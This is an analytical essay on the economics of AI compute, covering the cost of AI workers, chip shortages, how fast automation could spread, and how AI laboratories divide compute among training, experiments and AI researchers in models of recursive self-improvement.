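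If AI costs 3% as much as a person, it can also use about 33 times as much compute before the two cost the same. With a slope of 1, that extra compute could replace 1.5 OOMs of training, or three years of growth in the timing example. It would help much less on tasks beyond the range a model handles well. Redwood Research guesses that the cost of such tasks rises eightfold with each doubling of their length, so 33 times as much compute would let the model do tasks only about three times as long.

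### Demand for chips

All these estimates describe the cost of providing AI or what developers charge today. The price could differ from both if customers want more AI workers than the chips can run.

AI agents' use of models has recently grown much faster than the stock of chips. On OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many AI models, agents used 14 times as many tokens in August 2026 as in February, while people used 2.8 times as many, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. More than 85% of the agents' tokens were text that the model had already processed, which costs far less than new text but still takes up memory. OpenRouter is only one platform, so growth elsewhere may differ. The memory manufacturer Micron expects shortages to get worse in 2027 and 2028.

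The largest buyers' spending is also growing faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 and that its spending is growing fourfold a year. The computing power of newly sold chips grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. So companies like Anthropic are either taking a larger share of the world's chips or paying more for them.

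In a shortage, the price of an AI worker depends on what the highest bidders will pay. If the chips can run 40 million workers at a cost of $2 an hour each, but 100 million employers would pay $50, the price rises toward $50. A more efficient model then increases the number of AI workers before it lowers their price much. In its analysis of a possible compute crunch, Epoch AI expects the most capable models to become more expensive for those who can pay, while everyday users move to smaller models that quickly match today's best.

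Li and Bye worry more about a surplus of chips than a shortage. If a fifth of the compute they project for the end of 2027 served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Leading developers would earn only about $1 trillion a year, even if their revenue keeps growing fivefold annually. To sell that much compute, they would have to cut prices to roughly 20% to 40% of today's level or leave some of it idle. This calculation and the crunch forecast could both be right if the shortage comes first and the new data centers open later.

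### Gradual or sudden automation

Costly reasoning could make automation gradual. When an AI worker costs $200 an hour, businesses have a reason to replace only people who cost more than that, perhaps specialist lawyers or senior engineers. At $40 an hour, replacement makes sense in many more professions, and at $8, in most jobs in rich countries. People in lower-paid work would have years of warning.

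For this to happen, the AI has to be able to do the cheaper jobs while it is still too expensive for them, and its price has to fall slowly. If the price falls fivefold a year, it goes from $200 to $8 in two years, and if it falls tenfold, in less than a year and a half, which is hardly gradual. If it only halves each year, the drop takes almost five years. Redwood Research's 3% figure also counts against this account, since it suggests that current AI is already cheap at the tasks it can do.

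A lasting shortage of chips would be a better reason to expect gradual automation, because it would keep prices high even if the AI itself is cheap to run. At 2.6-fold growth a year and a multiplier of 1, the number of AI workers takes almost five years to grow from 1% to 100% of the human workforce. Even then, most of the increase comes in the final year, when the number rises from 38% to 100%.

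Expensive reasoning might also give a few rich organisations very capable AI early, with everyone else getting it soon afterwards. A government or large company with a million H100s could run 1,000 workers at a multiplier of 1,000. Each would cost $2,000 an hour at the assumed chip price, which is too much for any ordinary job but might be worth it for designing a drug or breaking into a rival's network. If costs then fall by Epoch AI's 5 to 10 times a year, the same worker would cost $2 an hour after three to four years. Many wages lie within a factor of ten of one another, so once the price falls below the highest of these, it could fall below most of the others within 12 to 17 months.

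This account holds only if long thinking keeps improving results at very high compute multipliers and tasks are valuable enough to justify its cost. AISI's hacking tests support the first condition within the range they cover, but HealthBench does not. The fall in costs must also come from AI needing less compute to run. If prices fall only because developers accept lower profits, the same chips can't run more workers, and automation stops spreading once those chips are fully used.

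On present evidence, the second account seems more likely for software, mathematics and hacking, where extra thinking works well and smaller models catch up quickly. It fits less well for jobs where feedback is slow. If longer thinking hardly helps with those jobs, spending more on it won't provide the capability early. Training has to reach the threshold first, and by then the AI may be affordable for most employers at the same time. The speed of automation would then depend mainly on how many chips there are and how fast organisations can change.

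## Dividing a laboratory's compute among training, experiments and AI researchers

AI research could ease the shortage of chips, because better algorithms let the same chips train stronger models and run more AI workers. AI systems now do part of that research, so an AI company must divide its chips among final training runs, experiments, AI researchers and paying customers. The two categories of training and runtime compute are too broad to describe this choice. Experiments fit neither category well, and runtime compute includes both serving customers, which brings in money this year, and running AI researchers, which improves next year's models.

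In a typical experiment, a team trains two small models, one with a new method and one without, and compares them. If the method helps, the team tries it on larger models. Each test is a training run, but no customer uses the resulting weights. What the company learns can reduce the compute needed to train or run every later model. The rule that gives runtime a share of $1/(1+m)$ assumes that algorithms stay the same, so it doesn't cover the compute used for these experiments.

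### Where the chips went

The best-documented split is OpenAI's for 2024. Epoch AI used press reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on running models and $1 billion on research compute. The $1 billion was only part of the research cost, which OpenAI spread over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years and counted $2 billion. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates research from training, so Epoch AI combined the two into $5 billion for research and development (R&D).

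Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs for models that OpenAI released or announced in the year to March 2025. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, which gives a cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion. Its estimate for all the models together was about $500 million.

| Use of OpenAI's compute in 2024 | Spending | Share |
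| --- | --- | --- |
| Final training runs | about $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research | about $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Running models, mostly for customers | $1.8 billion | 26% |

So the largest training run, whose size determines what AI can do in both Davidson's model and *GATE*, took well under a tenth of OpenAI's compute. The figures are rough, because they come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year, and they presumably leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. Experiments also use chips less efficiently than final runs, because chips sit idle between tests and some jobs fail, so experiments probably had a lower share of the operations than of the spending.

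In newer estimates based on stock-market filings from January 2026, Denain and Wu found that final training runs made up 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with about 10% at OpenAI. A company behind the frontier can copy what works elsewhere, so it probably needs fewer experiments and can spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax's share fits this expectation better than Z.ai's. But MiniMax's share would be about 12% without its video models, or somewhat higher if the research behind them were also excluded.

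For the leading American companies, only totals and partial figures are available after 2024. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. According to Epoch AI's work on who uses the world's AI chips, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute for all purposes in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

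The most useful piece of evidence on compute for AI researchers comes from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), which reports that the share of the company's research compute devoted to internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months. It doesn't give the share itself, but a share can't exceed 100%, so this one must have been 1% or less at the start of the year. If it had reached 10% by July, for example, it was 0.1% in January.

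Even a small share of a laboratory's compute can run many AI researchers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, based on the company's disclosed power capacity. At one chip per researcher, 5% of those chips could run 85,000 AI researchers. If each researcher needed ten times as much reasoning, the same chips could run 8,500.

### What a different split does

Suppose a laboratory divides one unit of compute between experiments ($E$) and AI researchers ($L$), and that progress is $\sqrt{E \times L}$. If 90% goes to experiments, progress is 0.30. With an equal split, it is 0.50. If each AI researcher then needs ten times as much reasoning to do the same work, the AI researchers' half of the compute supports a tenth as much research work, and progress falls by a factor of about 3.2, to 0.16.

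The square root is a CES function, like those in Davidson's model, with an elasticity of substitution $\varepsilon$ of 1. If experiments become 1% more expensive relative to labour, a company that minimises its costs raises its ratio of labour to experiments by $\varepsilon$%. The general formula with equal weights is

$$\text{progress} = \left[\tfrac{1}{2}E^{\,1-1/\varepsilon} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\,1-1/\varepsilon}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-1/\varepsilon}}$$

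Davidson's best guess for the tasks in his model corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.67. If the elasticity were zero, every experiment would need a fixed amount of labour, and any surplus of either would be useless.

| Elasticity | 90/10 split | 50/50 split | 50/50, ten times the reasoning | Best split with ten times the reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 (good substitutes) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 91/9, giving 0.28 |
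| 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 50/50, giving 0.16 |
| 0.5 (poor substitutes) | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 24/76, giving 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 9/91, giving 0.09 |

An uneven split reduces progress more when the two inputs are poor substitutes, because the scarce input limits how much the plentiful one can contribute. At an elasticity of 0.5, moving from 90/10 to 50/50 almost triples progress. Longer reasoning also reduces progress by a factor of 5.5 instead of 3.2.

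The last column matters most for a forecast. When AI researchers need more compute to run, a laboratory should move chips away from them if experiments are a good substitute and toward them if experiments are a poor one. So a forecaster who doesn't know the elasticity of substitution can't predict even whether longer reasoning would increase or decrease the AI researchers' share of chips.

### Evidence from four companies

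In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from how companies responded to prices. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. If companies minimise costs, then

$$\ln\frac{\text{research compute}}{\text{staff}} = \varepsilon \times \ln\frac{\text{wage}}{\text{price of compute}} + \text{constant}$$

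and the slope of the line through the data is the elasticity. It came out at 2.58, which would make compute and researchers good substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which researchers need experiments near the size of the company's largest models. This version calculates the number of such experiments as research compute divided by training compute, multiplied by a factor for how far researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. Each FLOP had become cheaper, but training runs had grown so fast that a frontier-sized experiment had become more expensive. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

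The two results lead to different forecasts once AI can replace human researchers. If researchers can substitute well for the compute used in experiments, progress can accelerate on a fixed stock of chips, as long as better algorithms add AI researchers faster than new ideas get harder to find. If they substitute poorly, extra AI researchers eventually have too few experiments to work with. Progress could then accelerate without limit only if ideas became easier to find as the field advanced, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

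Longer reasoning doesn't change the conditions for acceleration in the model, but it means the laboratory starts with fewer AI researchers. If each one does ten times as much reasoning, algorithms have to become ten times as efficient before the laboratory has as many AI researchers as it would otherwise have started with. If efficiency triples every year, that takes about two years.

The second version also makes research depend on the size of the final training run. If the final run grows tenfold and research compute stays the same, the laboratory can run only a tenth as many frontier-sized experiments. AI researchers that are better than people at extrapolating from small experiments would ease this limit.

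I would be a mistake to put much weight on either number.

The data don't include research compute, so Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That report seems to rest on the same $1 billion and $3 billion figures that Epoch AI declined to separate. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't affect the estimates if the true ratio stayed constant, but a changing ratio could distort both. The assumption matters most in the second version, where it fixes the number of frontier experiments at the same level every year. The headcounts also include sales and office staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

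Their robustness checks are also less reassuring than they suggest. When they calculated compute prices differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which changes the result from substitutes to complements. A later paper they both worked on calls the findings inconclusive.

### Returns to software research

In reports for Forethought, a research organisation, Davidson has continued his work on automated research by asking how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. If AI does all the research and the stock of chips is fixed, doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. Progress then accelerates if efficiency doubles more than once for each doubling of cumulative research, and slows if it doubles less than once.

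*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares the published estimates. A Forethought report by Daniel Eth and Davidson gives a range of 1 to 4. Another Forethought report, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, gives an estimate of 1.2 based on computer vision, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Other researchers studied computer chess and found 0.83.

Returns above 1 aren't enough if a shortage of experiments holds research back, and Davidson has separately discussed whether it does. Tadepalli also objects that the standard calculation implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than a leading scientist. Tadepalli's other objection is that the calculation uses the efficiency of training, although the number of AI researchers depends on the efficiency of running them.

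His own model therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work each chip does on those tasks. With fixed chips and staff, progress keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough. If only the work per chip improves, people become the bottleneck on the remaining tasks, and if only the share of tasks grows, the laboratory has to spread the same AI labour over more of them.

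Tadepalli measures the range of tasks using the length of task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, as measured by the nonprofit METR, and an estimate of how research work divides into short and long tasks. This gives returns of 3.45, far above the threshold. For efficiency, he estimates that the compute needed to run AI on a fixed task falls about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grow about 2.4-fold, which gives returns of 1.07. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations. He warns that the 49% isn't a probability, because he chose the inputs to span the published evidence.

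The returns are so close to the threshold of 1 that they would fall below it if longer thinking raised the compute per research task by more than about 6% a year without improving the work. The model leaves this out because it assumes a chip is equally productive on every task AI can do. In practice, the newest capabilities tend to need the most runtime compute.

How much ten times the reasoning would hurt depends on how far automation has gone. With Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61 between research tasks, it would have these effects on a laboratory whose chips could otherwise do the work of 100 AI researchers for each human one:

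| Share of research tasks AI can do | Research output, relative to people alone | With ten times the reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| 90% | 68 | 11 |

When AI can do 50% of research tasks, the people doing the other half are the main limit on output, and losing nine tenths of the AI researchers reduces output by only about a fifth. When AI can do 90% of tasks, the same loss reduces output by five sixths. Longer reasoning extends what AI can do but leaves compute for fewer AI researchers, so it sacrifices little output early in the automation of research and much more later.

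Tadepalli also leaves out the compute used for experiments and training, so a shortage of compute for either could stop the acceleration even if both of his conditions hold.

### How later forecasts divide the chips

*AI 2027* is a 2025 scenario in which an AI company automates its own research and reaches superintelligence within a few years. Its *Compute Forecast* projects that the leading company will use about 35% of its compute for experiments, 20% for synthetic data, 20% each for training runs and customers, and 5% to 10% for running AI researchers. It converts that last share into a number of copies and a working speed. Davidson's cap for AIs doing software research was higher, at 20%, but it applied to the whole world's compute.

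If the company divides its chips sensibly and the elasticity is 1, each use gets compute in proportion to its importance for progress. Shares of 35% for experiments and 7.5% for AI researchers then imply weights of about 0.82 for experiments and 0.18 for AI labour. With these weights, needing ten times as much reasoning for the same AI labour would slow progress by a factor of only 1.5, compared with 3.2 when the weights are equal. But if the weights are equal, the company has misallocated its chips, and dividing the same 42.5% evenly would speed up progress by about 30%.

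The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project published in December 2025, simulates this process. It uses the trend in task length to estimate how much effective compute an AI needs to automate coding fully. It then sets the share of coding tasks that AI can do at each lower level of effective compute, and combines AI and human coders in a production function. The model has separate amounts of compute for training, experiments and running automated coders. Reasoning time affects its capability forecast only indirectly, because the task lengths METR measured depend on how much reasoning time the models used in its tests.

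Like Davidson's model, it assumes how companies will divide their chips instead of calculating the best division, which is hard to define. A company that only wanted the strongest possible model at the end of the year should use all its chips for experiments until a particular date, then use them all for training. No company works like that, because it needs new models throughout the year.

A simpler test of the assumed shares is whether moving one chip from AI researchers to experiments would leave progress unchanged. It should, because otherwise the company could gain by moving more chips. In the square-root example, an extra chip for AI researchers adds nine times as much progress as an extra chip for experiments when experiments have 90% of the chips and AI researchers 10%, and the same amount when the split is even. A forecast that fails this test by a wide margin assumes that companies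 will pass up easy gains for years.

### Whether the feedback loop sustains itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, treat training, experiment and inference compute as separate inputs. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if all of these, and the number of human researchers, stopped growing. In their model, it would if

$$\text{return to research} \times \text{research gain from better AI} \times \text{AI gain from better algorithms} > 1$$

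They put the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On that scale, multiplying effective training compute by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points. So the loop sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%.

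Cunningham and colleagues estimated the current figure from a survey in which Anthropic's technical staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude's score had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold, and they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also expect that the gain per point is increasing, so the loop could become self-sustaining later.

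Their formulas also show how the division of compute affects the result. They model AI labour as the amount of inference compute multiplied by a term for the quality of the AI, and take the value of quality from the trade-off that Villalobos and Atkinson measured. With their numbers, ten times as much effective training compute is worth between 10 and 100 times as much inference compute, which is a tradeoff slope $m$ of about 1 to 2. If the return to research is 1, the condition becomes

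$$m \times \text{share of R\&D spending used to run AI researchers} > 1$$

If $m$ is 2, more than half of all R&D spending would have to go to running AI researchers, and if $m$ is 1, spending all of it on them would only just reach the threshold. A high slope makes it harder to replace training with longer thinking but strengthens the feedback loop, because each better model saves more runtime compute.

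This version assumes that companies spend money where it helps most. With $m$ equal to 2, AI researchers would need to take about 28% of R&D spending to produce the 9% estimate. OpenAI used at most 1% of its research compute for coding inference at the start of 2026, which casts doubt on that estimate. Either the productivity gains were much smaller than staff believed, or companies were spending far too little on AI labour. The 100-fold increase that followed fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first. Cunningham and colleagues found no published data on the share of R&D spending that goes to AI researchers.

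Moving too many chips away from training could also weaken the loop. They cite evidence that much past algorithmic progress helped mainly at large scale. In the extreme case they describe, better algorithms stop improving AI once those algorithms need more training compute than is available. AI researchers could then keep making discoveries that their company couldn't use until it built a larger training cluster.

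### What the laboratories report

Anthropic has published the most direct figures on how much research AI does. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic's researchers sorted its model development work into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of this work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

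Even if Claude could do that 26% alone and without limit, total research output could rise only about 2.2-fold under Tadepalli's formula, because people would still have to do the rest. This is well below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported months earlier, when Claude led a smaller share. Most of the reported gain would have to come from work where Claude helps but doesn't lead, unless the staff overestimated it.

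The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude writes so much of Anthropic's code that human review has already become the bottleneck. If review takes a fifth of the time on a project and AI makes everything else instantaneous, the project goes only five times as fast. Running more AI programmers wouldn't raise that limit, but using the same chips to check code might.

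All of these figures come from the companies themselves. Anthropic used its own models to make the automation ratings and published only the totals, so outsiders can't check individual tasks. OpenAI says its usage figures don't measure research progress on their own. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses an Anthropic risk report, cites METR's earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys of this kind. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, finds that public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary company releases.

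Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish their spending on experiments, staff and inference for research, and how each changes over time. They also suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, as an inexpensive way to learn how well researchers and compute substitute for each other. Randomly assigning teams different amounts of AI labour and experiment compute would be more reliable, and would directly show how much progress a laboratory loses when its AI researchers need longer to think.
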